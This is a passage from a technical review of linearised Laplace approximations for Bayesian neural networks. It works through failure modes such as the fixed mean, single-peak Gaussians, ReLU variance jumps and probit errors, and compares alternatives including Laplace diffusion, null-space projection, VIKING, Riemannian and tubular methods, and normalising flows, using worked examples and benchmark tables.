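The mean recovers sooner than the variance because moving it needs only one active unit, at a penalty that grows with $\sqrt M$. Reducing the variance requires narrowing the weights of all $M$ units, at a penalty that grows with $M$. A suitable $\tau$ at $c=\tfrac12$ recovers the exact posterior's mean, and one at $c=1$ recovers its variance, but no schedule of this form recovers both.

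Accepting $c=1$ may introduce little error when data are plentiful. The exact posterior mean is the least-squares prediction multiplied by $\alpha/(\alpha+d)$, which is 100/105 in the example above, so the tempered mean is only 5% too large. The result covers linear networks with one hidden layer, and the right schedule for deeper nonlinear networks may differ.

Tempering changes the posterior but still predicts with the original network. Linearising in the weights replaces that network with a linear approximation and uses the same posterior. Linearisation could not undo this collapse, because the mean of a linearised prediction is the network's output at the Gaussian's mean weights, which are all zero in this example.

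## When do linearised predictions go wrong?

Linearised predictions usually score better than sampled ones, but in regression the linearised mean is always the MAP network's output, so averaging over the posterior can't correct a bad point estimate. The distribution around that mean is always Gaussian, so it can't be skewed or have two peaks.

### A mean that never moves

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the fixed mean as an advantage, because competing methods often give up some accuracy for better-calibrated uncertainty. It also points out that the linearised mean stays the same when users adjust the prior precision after training, as they often do to get better error bars. This is inconsistent, because training with a different prior precision would almost certainly have led to different weights.

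The one-weight network $f=\tanh(wx)$ shows how large the discrepancy can be. Trained on one observation $y=1$ at $x=1$, with noise variance 0.1 and prior precision 1, it predicts 0.76 at $x=1$, and the linearised output has a standard deviation of 0.25. Raising the prior precision to 10 after training cuts the standard deviation to 0.12 and leaves the mean at 0.76. Retraining with a prior precision of 10 gives $w=0.46$ and a prediction of 0.43, which is below 0.76 by 2.7 times the standard deviation of 0.12.

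The prior precision $\delta$ matters most away from the data. In parameter directions that the data leave unconstrained, the posterior variance is $1/\delta$, so dividing $\delta$ by four doubles their contribution to the standard deviation of a new prediction. These directions contribute nothing to the linearised variance at the training inputs, so the training predictions are little help in choosing $\delta$.

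### One Gaussian peak

In the same example, the linearised output at $x=1$ has 17% of its probability above 1, which a tanh can never reach. The exact distribution is skewed, bunched just below 1 with a long tail of lower values.

A Gaussian around one trained solution also misses other solutions that fit equally well. For example, a network with a single bump-shaped unit, $f(x,b)=e^{-(x-b)^2}$, and a standard normal prior on $b$ might be trained on one observation, $y=0.5$ at $x=0$, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The bump fits the observation if its centre $b$ is near 0.83 or −0.83. At $x=1$ these two solutions predict 0.97 and 0.04, and the exact posterior gives each half the probability. If training stops at 0.83, the linearised prediction is 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

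Sampling from the same Gaussian would also miss the second solution, so the error comes from the Laplace approximation, and linearisation can't correct it. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* describes the Laplace posterior as a local estimate around one trained solution. An ensemble can cover several solutions. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest this may be why ensembles of as few as five separately trained networks generally predict better than a single Gaussian.

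### How narrow does the posterior have to be?

*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) splits the method into two approximations. The first is the first-order expansion of the network. The second is a quadratic approximation to the loss of the resulting linear model, which isn't needed if the noise is Gaussian.

The expansion is accurate if the posterior is narrow compared with the distance over which the network's slope changes. Suppose that along some direction the output has slope $j$ and curvature $h$, and the posterior has standard deviation $s$. The neglected shift $\tfrac12hs^2$ should then be much smaller than the linear spread $js$. For the tanh network with prior precision 1, the shift is 0.12 and the spread is 0.25, so even this one-weight network fails the condition. Large networks violate it far more severely because their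 posteriors are wide in the many directions that the data barely constrain.

Linearisation can still work when it approximates the network badly away from the MAP estimate. For the network $f=w_1w_2$, for example, it matches the exact posterior's prediction despite this error.

The linearisation error is harmful if an unconstrained direction affects new predictions only through the network's curvature. Suppose all the training inputs are below 2, and the network contains the term $w\,u\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$ with standard normal priors on $w$ and $u$. The term is zero on the training data, so the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior, and their MAP values are zero. At $x=3$ the term equals $wu$. Its derivative with respect to each weight is the other weight, which is zero at the MAP, so the linearised variance from this term is zero. Under the exact posterior, $wu$ is a product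 of two independent standard normal variables and has a standard deviation of 1. Sampling handles this term correctly, because the Laplace-GGN Gaussian for these two weights is the exact posterior.

We therefore can't tell from a disagreement between sampling and linearisation which is wrong. Kristiadi and colleagues rely on such a disagreement when they warn against linearisation as a general-purpose method for covariances that don't come from the GGN matrix. Their warning is still a good reason to check before applying linearisation to a Gaussian with such a covariance.

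The Laplace derivation also requires the gradient of the log posterior to be zero at the centre of the Gaussian. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example with layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. The weights found by training were not an optimum of the network's posterior or of the linearised model's. This is because halving the weights that feed a normalised layer leaves the output unchanged but raises the prior density, so the posterior always favours smaller weights.

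Normalisation layers also make the error bars depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights that feed into them. Halving those weights leaves the network's function unchanged but doubles the corresponding Jacobian entries. In directions where only the prior limits the posterior, this doubles the output's standard deviation.

### Jumps in the error bars of ReLU networks

The linearised variance depends on derivatives, and the derivative of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 where the unit switches on. Take $f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x+b)$, where $b$ has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The linearised standard deviation is 0 just to the left of $x=0$ and 0.5 just to the right. Sampling $b$ instead gives a standard deviation that changes smoothly and is 0.29 at $x=0$.

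Foong and colleagues saw such discontinuities when they linearised a ReLU network with 50 hidden units on a one-dimensional dataset. They therefore used only tanh networks for the Laplace methods in their regression benchmark, so the benchmark's good results for linearisation don't cover ReLU networks.

Later experiments used linearised ReLU networks successfully, so the jumps don't necessarily ruin average scores. They are still a problem for anyone who reads an error bar at a single input. They also cause problems for gradient-based searches for inputs with high uncertainty, because the gradient contains no information about the jumps.

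### How uncertain should a model be at its training points?

Miani and colleagues prove that linearised Laplace with the full GGN covariance keeps some variance at every training input. Let $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest singular values of the stacked training Jacobian $\mathbf J$. For a network with $C$ outputs, the variance summed over the outputs at a training input $x$ satisfies

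$$\frac{C\,\gamma_{\min}^2}{\gamma_{\min}^2+\delta}\;\le\;\text{tr}\bigl(J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{C\,\gamma_{\max}^2}{\gamma_{\max}^2+\delta}$$

In the proof, $\mathbf J\Sigma\mathbf J^\top$ is written in terms of the singular values $\gamma_i$. Each output's variance is then a weighted average of the values $\gamma_i^2/(\gamma_i^2+\delta)$, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. From the lower bound, Miani and colleagues conclude that linearised Laplace underfits with high probability, even on noise-free data.

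That conclusion depends on a simplification. They set the curvature of the likelihood to the identity matrix, which for regression means a noise variance of 1. Repeating the proof with noise variance $\sigma^2$ changes both bounds:

$$\frac{C\,\sigma^2\gamma_{\min}^2}{\gamma_{\min}^2+\delta\sigma^2}\;\le\;\text{tr}\bigl(J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{C\,\sigma^2\gamma_{\max}^2}{\gamma_{\max}^2+\delta\sigma^2}$$

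The upper bound is always below $C\sigma^2$, so with one output the model uncertainty at a training point is smaller than the noise variance. Both bounds go to zero with the noise. The example with the network $f=w_1w_2$ has one training point and one singular value, with $\gamma^2=1.98$. The bounds coincide and give the variance found earlier, 0.00995, for a noise variance of 0.01. Setting the noise variance to 1 with the same trained weights raises the model's variance to 0.66. The remedy for low-noise regression data is therefore to estimate the noise variance instead of leaving it at 1.

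Some variance at a noisy training point is also correct, because one noisy measurement doesn't determine the underlying value. For $f=w_1w_2$, the exact posterior has almost the same variance there as the linearised one. Miani and colleagues define underfitting as a change in the mean prediction on the training data, and linearisation never changes that mean in regression.

The lower bound also requires $\mathbf J$ to have full row rank, which is impossible with fewer weights than training outputs. The smallest singular value is then zero, so the bound only implies that the variance is not negative. In a regression with 44,000 weights and 600,000 training outputs, the average variance per output can't exceed $44{,}000/600{,}000$ of the noise variance, or about 7%.

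Clean labels can leave linearised classifiers underconfident on their own training data, whereas clean targets in regression narrow the error bars. A confidently classified point has a small $\Lambda=p(1-p)$, so it barely narrows the posterior. Suppose the prior precision is 1 and the only training point has $p=0.999$ and a Jacobian of squared length 100. Its logit variance is $100/(100\Lambda+1)\approx91$, and the probit formula lowers its probability to 0.76. Other training points with similar Jacobians would reduce this variance, but only slightly each if the network classified them as confidently.

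### Errors in the class probabilities

Classification also requires converting Gaussian logits to class probabilities. With two classes, the probit formula is accurate. Kristiadi and colleagues compared it with numerical integration over a wide range of means and standard deviations and found a largest error of 0.018. Estimates from random draws had a largest error of 0.185 with 100 draws and 0.017 with 10,000.

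The multi-class formula can do much worse because it ignores covariances between logits. Suppose three logits have means 4, 0 and 0, and all their uncertainty is a shared shift with variance 25. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect the softmax, so the correct probability of the top class is 0.96. The formula shrinks each logit separately and gives 0.63.

Independent logits produce the opposite error. If two logits each have variance $v$, the difference between them has variance $2v$, but the formula shrinks that difference as if its variance were $v$, so the prediction is overconfident.

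Kristiadi and colleagues show that the formula was underconfident even near the training data for a small tanh network with an exact-Hessian posterior. On CIFAR-10, with a last-layer posterior, the formula gave an ECE of 3.8%, compared with 4.9% for 10,000 draws, and the same NLL of 0.161. Two offsetting errors may explain the lower ECE, as with the larger drop on Fashion-MNIST, so it isn't evidence of a good posterior. Sampling the logits instead of using the formula avoids this problem.

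### What diagonal and KFAC covariances lose

The results so far assume a full GGN covariance, which few large networks can afford. Miani and colleagues expect diagonal and KFAC versions to have even more variance at the training points. For the diagonal version, one can prove it for the total. Weighted by $\Lambda$ and summed over the training data, the linearised variance is

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\delta}\;\text{ (full)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i\frac{G_{ii}}{G_{ii}+\delta}\;\text{ (diagonal)}$$

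where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the GGN matrix $G$ and $G_{ii}$ are its diagonal entries. The two sets of numbers have the same sum, but the diagonal entries are never more spread out than the eigenvalues. Since $\lambda/(\lambda+\delta)$ flattens as $\lambda$ grows, evening out the numbers can only raise the total. In the two-weight network, the totals are 0.995 and 1.98, so the diagonal version doubles the variance. The same argument covers a covariance that keeps exact blocks for each layer. It doesn't cover KFAC, which also approximates the blocks, and Deng and colleagues point out that the errors of such approximations are hard to measure theoretically.

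Discarding correlations also reduces the difference in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In a toy regression, Miani and colleagues found that uncertainty rose in a gap between data clusters with fully correlated Laplace posteriors, but not with diagonal and other sparse ones.

In a larger experiment, Miani and colleagues used a network with 4 million weights, trained on celebrity photographs with three kinds of face left out. They tested whether each method assigned higher uncertainty to those faces, and to photographs of food, than to ordinary test images. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The first column of scores is for the correlated version of linearised Laplace, which used a low-rank approximation that keeps correlations between weights.

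| Unfamiliar images | Linearised, correlated | Linearised, diagonal | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Bald | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Mustache | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

With a diagonal covariance, the scores for the three left-out kinds of face were near or below chance. The correlated version matched or beat the ensemble on all three.

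### Choosing which weights to treat as uncertain

Another way to save memory is to keep all the correlations, but only among some of the weights. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) proposed this for linearised Laplace. After training, the method selects a small subset of the weights, fits a Gaussian to them, and fixes the rest at their trained values.

Raha and colleagues prove that, on average over inputs, fixing some of the weights never widens the error bars. The same is true at every single input, because fixing weights amounts to conditioning the Gaussian on their values, and conditioning never increases the variance of a linear function of Gaussian variables.

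The remaining variance depends on which weights are kept. The data often leave a weight unconstrained because it barely affects the output. One natural rule, keeping the weights with the smallest diagonal entries in the precision matrix because their posteriors look widest, can therefore keep weights that add little variance to predictions. With 100 training points, a noise variance and prior precision of 1, and uncorrelated weights, a weight with a typical squared gradient of 1 adds about 0.01 to the variance of a prediction. A weight with a squared gradient of 0.0001 has a posterior variance about 100 times larger but adds only about 0.0001.

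Raha and colleagues instead keep the weights with the largest average squared gradients, a method called Gradient-Laplace. They prove that, among subsets of the same size, this choice comes closest to the full linearised variance with probability approaching one as the data grow, while the smallest-diagonal rule does worst. The theorem requires equal prior variances and a structure in which every pair of weights interacts in the same way. It also requires $k^3\log P/N$ to approach zero, where $k$ is the number of weights kept. In one of their own experiments, with $k=100$, 11,001 weights and at most 16,000 observations, this quantity is at least about 580, so the theorem offers little guidance at that size.

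The experiments nevertheless support Gradient-Laplace. They used a song-dating dataset with a network of 98,801 weights and a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a network of 1.7 million weights. Gradient-Laplace matched the full linearised standard deviations more closely than the smallest-diagonal rule or a rule that keeps the last $k$ weights. A second method, Greedy-Laplace, starts with twice as many candidates and uses correlations to narrow them down, and it did even better on the deepest image network. On the song data, nominal 95% intervals from the smallest-diagonal rule contained fewer than 95% of the true answers at every subset size.

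The differences also affected decisions. In the Wheel Bandit, a program repeatedly chooses one of five options and must learn that one of them gives a high reward in a rare situation (9.75% of cases). The program draws a possible reward for each option from the linearised predictive and picks the option with the highest draw. Over 16,000 rounds, both new methods lost much less reward than the older selection rules when they kept 500 weights. Choosing by the MAP prediction alone did badly because it did not lead the program to explore.

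If the full linearised variance is too large, a subset that underestimates it may be better calibrated than the subset that matches it most closely. The theorem also averages over ordinary inputs, so it offers no guarantee for unfamiliar ones.

### When only the last layer is uncertain

Sampling and linearisation agree if only the last layer's weights are uncertain, because the output is already linear in them. Write the network as $f(x)=W\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi(x)$ holds the activations of the layer before. For one output with $b$ fixed, both methods give

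$$\text{mean}=W_{\text{MAP}}\,\phi(x)+b,\qquad\text{variance}=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma_W\,\phi(x)$$

With a last-layer posterior, sampled and linearised predictions differ only because of Monte Carlo noise or the formula used for class probabilities. Some published comparisons therefore can't show the effect of linearisation. For example, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations* uses a last-layer posterior for both of the baselines labelled as sampled and linearised Laplace in its CIFAR-scale experiments.

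Sampled and linearised predictions can agree and still be wrong. A last-layer posterior leaves out uncertainty about the features, so two inputs with the same $\phi(x)$ get the same error bars even if one is unlike anything in the training data. Miani and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar images by the variance of their logits under a last-layer posterior, and compared this with using the MAP network's highest class probability. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 0.81 for the last-layer variance and 0.87 for the MAP score. For one trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, it was 0.91 and 0.96. The last-layer variance did better for a network trained on clothing and tested on digits, at 0.77 against 0.71.

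### Far from the data

Bayesian optimisation depends heavily on predictions at unfamiliar inputs. It looks for the input that maximises or minimises a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the outcome of a laboratory experiment. A fast model predicts the function, and a rule called an acquisition function combines the prediction with its error bar to choose the next input to try.

*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) tested linearised Laplace for Bayesian optimisation on two standard two-dimensional functions and on a search for the image closest to a given handwritten digit. Each search started from 20 random inputs and stayed within fixed bounds. Linearised Laplace did at least as well as an ordinary Gaussian process. On the image task, it found a close match within a few steps, while the Gaussian process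 did about as badly as random search.

Without bounds, linearised ReLU networks can fail completely. Far from the data, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input, and its linearised standard deviation also grows linearly. Along a ray at distance $t$, the mean is roughly $at$ and the standard deviation roughly $bt$. A common acquisition function for maximisation adds $\beta$ standard deviations to the mean:

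$$at+\beta\,bt=(a+\beta b)\,t$$

If $a+\beta b$ is positive, the score keeps rising with distance, so the rule always ranks a more distant point higher. This can happen even if the predicted value is falling. With $a=-1$, $b=1$ and $\beta=2$, the score still grows by 1 for every unit of distance.

The true function can also lie outside error bars that grow with distance. If it levels off, then at large distances the prediction stays about $|a|/b$ standard deviations away from it. With $a=5$ and $b=1$, the error is about five standard deviations.

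Classification is less vulnerable because the growing variance offsets the growing logit. If the logit's mean and standard deviation grow at rates $a$ and $b$, the scaled logit in the probit formula approaches $1.6\,a/b$. With $a=b$, the probability therefore levels off at 0.83 instead of approaching 1, but with $a=5b$ it levels off above 0.999.

Kristiadi and colleagues recommend setting bounds on the search and drawing the initial inputs at random within them, which reduces the problem but does not solve it. They also suggest using other activation functions, or an acquisition function that avoids regions where the network has become linear. Such an acquisition function would keep the search near existing data, a restriction they think may be worth accepting for the network's accuracy.

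## Can the posterior be changed so that sampling works?

Yes, several methods keep the original network as the predictor and change the distribution over its weights, and some predict about as well as the MAP network or better. In the network $f=w_1w_2$, sampling fails because the Gaussian is wide along $(1,-1)$, and a straight line in that direction leaves the curve of good weights. A method can fix this by removing or reducing the Gaussian's spread in that direction, or by bending the samples to follow the curve.

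### Recomputing the curvature along a random walk

Roy and colleagues replace the single Gaussian draw with a random walk that they call Laplace diffusion. The walk starts at the MAP estimate. At each of $T$ steps, it computes the $k$ leading eigenvectors $U_t$ of the GGN matrix at the current weights, with their eigenvalues $\Lambda_t$, and then takes a small random step in those directions:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\,U_t\,(\Lambda_t+\delta I)^{-1/2}\,\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_k)$$

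The weights at the end of the walk are one draw, and the original network uses them to make the prediction. If the GGN matrix were the same everywhere, many short steps would give the same distribution as a single long step. The matrix is constant for the linearised network, so linearised Laplace corresponds to a walk with a single step. The full theory of such walks also includes a drift term, which Roy and colleagues leave out because it takes too much computation.

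The table compares the walk with the MAP network and with linearised predictions, all at the same prior precision, which was tuned for ordinary sampling.

| Dataset | Accuracy, MAP | Accuracy, linearised | Accuracy, diffusion | NLL, MAP | NLL, linearised | NLL, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 0.042 | 0.306 | 0.042 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 86.2% | 90.6% | 0.279 | 0.423 | 0.275 |
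| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 86.3% | 90.5% | 0.333 | 0.614 | 0.345 |

This is a very large improvement over ordinary sampling, which reached 14.6%, 9.8% and 71.7% on these datasets. The main results give an NLL of 0.001 on Fashion-MNIST, which is impossible at 90.6% accuracy. The model assigns at most 50% probability to the true class of a misclassified image, so the errors alone contribute at least 0.065 to the NLL. The table therefore uses the appendix's value of 0.275. The appendix also differs from the main results on CIFAR-10, with a lower accuracy (88.9%) and a higher NLL (0.403).

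The walk restores the MAP network's performance but adds little to it. A Fashion-MNIST network had an AUROC of 0.759 for detecting handwritten digits with the walk and 0.757 without it. A CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.862 for detecting photographs of house numbers with the walk and 0.878 without it. A simpler method called SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during further training, had a lower NLL than the walk on MNIST (0.032) and Fashion-MNIST (0.259). SWAG also samples the original network. Roy and colleagues suggest that it works because further training near the optimum roughly imitates their walk.

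The experiments don't isolate the effect of recomputing the curvature, because the walk also leaves out most directions. With 2,000 iterations of the eigenvector algorithm, the walk moves in at most 2,000 directions at a time, which is about 5% of the 44,000 dimensions of the MNIST network and about 2% of those of the CIFAR-10 network. Ordinary sampling moves in every direction, with the full prior variance in those the data don't constrain.

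In the two-weight network, leaving out the null space is enough to make sampling work. The GGN matrix at equal weights has a single leading direction, $(1,1)$, so the walk stays on the line $w_1=w_2$. One long step along that line gives a sampled mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10, close to the exact posterior's 0.986 and 0.10. Recomputing the direction changes nothing because it is the same everywhere on the line.

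Omitting the null space also removes real uncertainty. If the network contains the term $w\,u\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$ and all the training inputs are below 2, the walk leaves both weights at zero. The term's standard deviation at $x=3$ is then 0, while the exact value is 1.

Roy and colleagues describe a companion walk that would keep this uncertainty. It moves only along the curved surface of weights that preserve the training predictions. They prove that, for the original network, the walk's predictions have zero variance at every training input, and positive variance at a new input if some path along the surface changes the prediction there. In a toy regression they alternated the two walks to get the full distribution, but their image benchmarks used only the walk that omits the null space.

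The main obstacle to using the method is the computation and memory it needs. Every step of every draw needs a new eigendecomposition. If the walk lasts one unit of time, the MNIST step size of 0.05 means 20 steps, so 20 draws need 400 decompositions and about 800,000 GGN-vector products. On CIFAR-10, storing 5,000 directions for 270,000 weights takes 1.4 billion numbers.

### Sampling only from the null space

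Miani and colleagues make the opposite choice and keep only the null space. Their projected posterior is

$$q(\theta)=\mathcal{N}\bigl(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\;\delta^{-1}P_0\bigr)$$

where $P_0$ is the projection onto the null space of the GGN matrix at the MAP estimate. The prior precision $\delta$ has a closed form under their approximation to the marginal likelihood: the number of constrained directions divided by the squared length of the MAP weights. (Their printed formula has this ratio upside down, but their derivation leads to the version given here.)

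They prove that every draw leaves the training predictions exactly unchanged, but only in the linearised network. The same draws damage the original network the most, as the two-weight example shows when the null-space variance is 1.

| Distribution over the weights | Variance along $(1,1)$ | Variance along $(1,-1)$ | Sampled mean | Sampled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-GGN | 0.005 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
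| Laplace diffusion | 0.005 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Projected posterior | 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Linearised predictions from the projected posterior have the right mean, 0.99, but a standard deviation of zero. The exact standard deviation is 0.10 because the observation is noisy. Miani and colleagues present the method for use on low-noise data and leave noisy data as an open problem.

Their algorithm avoids a very large matrix inversion. Projecting a vector $\varepsilon$ directly requires

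$$P_0\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon-\mathbf{J}^\top(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{J}\,\varepsilon$$

For MNIST, $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top$ is 600,000 by 600,000, but the corresponding matrix for a batch of 16 images is only 160 by 160. A direction is in the full null space exactly when it is in the null space of every batch, so the algorithm projects onto each batch's null space in turn and repeats the cycle. These alternating projections converge to the projection onto the full null space, though slowly if different batches constrain nearly the same directions. Miani and colleagues estimate that one pass through the data takes about as much computation as an epoch of training. They used 1,000 iterations for their smaller image classifiers.

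On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the projected posterior had the same accuracy and NLL as the MAP network to three decimal places. Its predictions were linearised, so this result agrees with the theorem but is not evidence that sampling the original network works. The comparison with the diagonal and last-layer Laplace baselines is uneven because they used the original network.

The variance of the linearised outputs was more useful. For a Fashion-MNIST network tested on handwritten digits, it had an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.714 for the MAP network's highest class probability. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers the difference was much smaller, 0.881 against 0.874.

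For models with many outputs, Miani and colleagues preserve each training example's loss instead of all its outputs. This loss-projected version needs only one constraint per image, whatever the number of classes, and to first order its guarantee also covers the original network. But one constraint still lets other combinations of the logits change. Even with linearised predictions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.4% to 85.5% and the NLL rose from 0.422 to 2.643. On MNIST the average confidence was 81% at an accuracy of 95%, so the model was clearly underconfident, although they report better calibration.

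The largest experiment applied this version to an image transformer with 28 million weights, trained on ImageNet. It used five draws and 15 iterations of alternating projections.

| Measure | MAP | Loss-projected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 71.6% |
| NLL | 1.358 | 1.427 |
| ECE | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar scenes | 0.751 | 0.756 |

Miani and colleagues don't say whether these predictions were linearised. The experiment shows that the projections are feasible at this size, but their effect on the predictions was mixed.

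### Learning one width for each subspace

Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, keep both subspaces and learn how wide the Gaussian should be in each:

$$\Sigma=\sigma_0^2\,P_0+\sigma_1^2\,(I-P_0)$$

The method draws a random vector, splits it into its null-space and constrained parts, scales each by its own standard deviation and runs the original network with the resulting weights. Gradient steps on the evidence lower bound then adjust $\sigma_0$, $\sigma_1$ and the centre of the Gaussian. In the two-weight network, this family of Gaussians contains the best full-covariance variational Gaussian, which gives sampled predictions with a mean of 0.985 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

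The null space changes whenever the centre moves, and a full projection after every update would take too long. Fadel and colleagues instead update a running draw with one batch at a time:

$$\varepsilon_t=P_t\bigl(\sqrt\gamma\,\varepsilon_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,\eta_t\bigr),\qquad\eta_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Here $P_t$ projects onto the current batch's null space, $\eta_t$ is fresh noise, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the influence of earlier batches fades. Each projection takes ten iterations of a linear solver, with a backward pass in each iteration, whereas ordinary training takes one backward pass per update.

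They evaluated the image classifiers with 20 draws and mention linearised predictions only for a toy regression. For Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used a network with 21.7 million weights.

| Dataset | Accuracy, MAP | Accuracy, VIKING | NLL, MAP | NLL, VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 99.1% | 0.070 | 0.055 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.3% | 90.0% | 0.410 | 0.332 |
| SVHN | 94.7% | 96.0% | 0.201 | 0.177 |
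| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 87.7% | 0.536 | 0.407 |
| Imagenette | 85.2% | 88.7% | 0.481 | 0.403 |

VIKING beat the MAP network on every dataset, but the CIFAR-10 baseline was weak. Miani and colleagues reported a MAP accuracy of 89.4% with networks of the same design, and Roy and colleagues reported 91.3%, both above VIKING's 87.7%. Some of the gain may therefore come from better training of the centre. An ensemble of five networks was more accurate than VIKING on all four datasets where the paper compares them, but the ensemble's reported NLLs are doubtful. An ensemble's NLL can't exceed the average NLL of its members, yet the Fashion-MNIST ensemble scored 0.670, while single networks with the same settings scored 0.410.

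In a smaller experiment that separates sampling from training, Fadel and colleagues fixed a trained Fashion-MNIST network and tuned only the Gaussian's two standard deviations. This gave good sampled predictions, and moving the Gaussian's centre as well improved them. So a straight-line Gaussian around an ordinary trained network can work if its standard deviations suit the original network.

The objective also favours narrow posteriors. Fadel and colleagues multiply the KL penalty, which otherwise often dominates training, by a factor between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. They also set the prior's variance equal to $\sigma_0^2$, so narrowing the null-space part also narrows the prior and incurs no direct penalty. The learned widths therefore depend much more on how well the sampled networks fit than on a prior belief about the weights.

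### Bending the draws along the loss surface

The Riemannian approach turns each Gaussian draw into a curved path. In *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, Bergamin and colleagues treat the loss as a height above the space of weights. A small step $\varepsilon$ then has the squared length

$$\|\varepsilon\|^2+\bigl(\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)^\top\varepsilon\bigr)^2$$

so climbing makes a step longer. In the two-weight network, one standard deviation along $(1,-1)$ leads to the weights $(1.70,\,0.29)$, where the gradient has length 87. A step of 0.01 straight uphill from there has length 0.87, while a step of 0.01 along the contour keeps its length.

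The method draws a vector from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian and uses it as the starting velocity of a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface. For this surface the path $c(t)$ satisfies

$$c''(t)=-\frac{c'(t)^\top\,\nabla^2\mathcal{L}\;c'(t)}{1+\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2}\;\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

The weights at $t=1$ are the draw. Where the loss curves upwards along the path, the acceleration points downhill and turns the path back towards weights with lower loss. Each evaluation of the equation requires a gradient and a Hessian-vector product, and a solver needs many evaluations per draw.

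This correction can go too far. If a model has one weight and its posterior is exactly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, no correction is needed, but a draw that should land at 1 lands at 0.89 because climbing takes up part of the path's length. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a draw that should land at 0.1 lands at about 0.04, so the distortion gets worse as data accumulate and the posterior narrows.

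*Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric* (2023) instead uses the Fisher matrix to measure the length of a step by how much it changes the predicted distribution of the answers. In linear regression this matrix is constant, so the paths are straight and the Gaussian stays correct. For generative models, *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses the loss surface again, on the grounds that the Fisher version is less efficient.

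*Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025), the current version of the tubular Riemannian paper, avoids solving for geodesics. The method finds 30 directions in which the loss curves steeply, then builds a 40-point path that starts at the MAP estimate and moves away from those directions. After each small step, a gradient correction pulls the path back towards low loss. To draw a sample, the method picks one of the 40 points at random and adds Gaussian noise in the 30 steep directions. Validation data determine the scale of the noise, and the original network makes the prediction.

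The table gives the results on CIFAR-100, averaged over five trained networks. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number chosen on validation data. The linearised baseline also covers all the weights, has the same rank and uses validation data to set its width.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 74.3% | 1.040 | 0.096 |
| MAP with temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.960 | 0.028 |
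| Linearised Laplace, rank 30 | 74.3% | 0.985 | 0.041 |
| Tubular Laplace, sampled | 74.4% | 0.951 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble | 77.9% | 0.805 | 0.017 |

Here a sampled method beat a tuned linearised one, though the two used different priors. On ImageNet, temperature scaling had lower NLL and ECE than the tubular method. On a small sine regression, tuned linearised Laplace did better.

The curved path contributed almost nothing on CIFAR-100. On three networks, adding the noise only at the MAP estimate gave an NLL of 0.958 and an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.956 and 0.016 for the full path. Recomputing the steep directions at every point added 89 minutes per network and barely changed the scores. David also found that the paths in the sine regression did not follow the valley, because the training loss did not stay near its MAP value.

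Random directions gave a lower NLL but a higher ECE than steep directions in all five networks. Much of the method's success may therefore come from perturbing the weights in only a few directions by a well-chosen amount.

### Reshaping the Gaussian with a normalising flow

A normalising flow is a chain of simple invertible functions that turns one distribution into another. Kristiadi and colleagues apply one to a Laplace Gaussian and train it on the evidence lower bound. The resulting distribution can be skewed, unlike a Gaussian. In their logistic regression with two weights, the flow reduced the discrepancy with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from 0.040 to 0.002, compared with 0.016 for a variational Gaussian.

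They then used flows for the last-layer posteriors of image classifiers. The Laplace and flow predictions were averages over 20 draws, and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions were averages over 600. The table gives the NLL, and the flows in it each consist of 30 functions.

| Dataset | MAP | MAP with temperature scaling | Laplace | Flow | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.312 | 0.269 | 0.308 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
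| CIFAR-10 | 0.170 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
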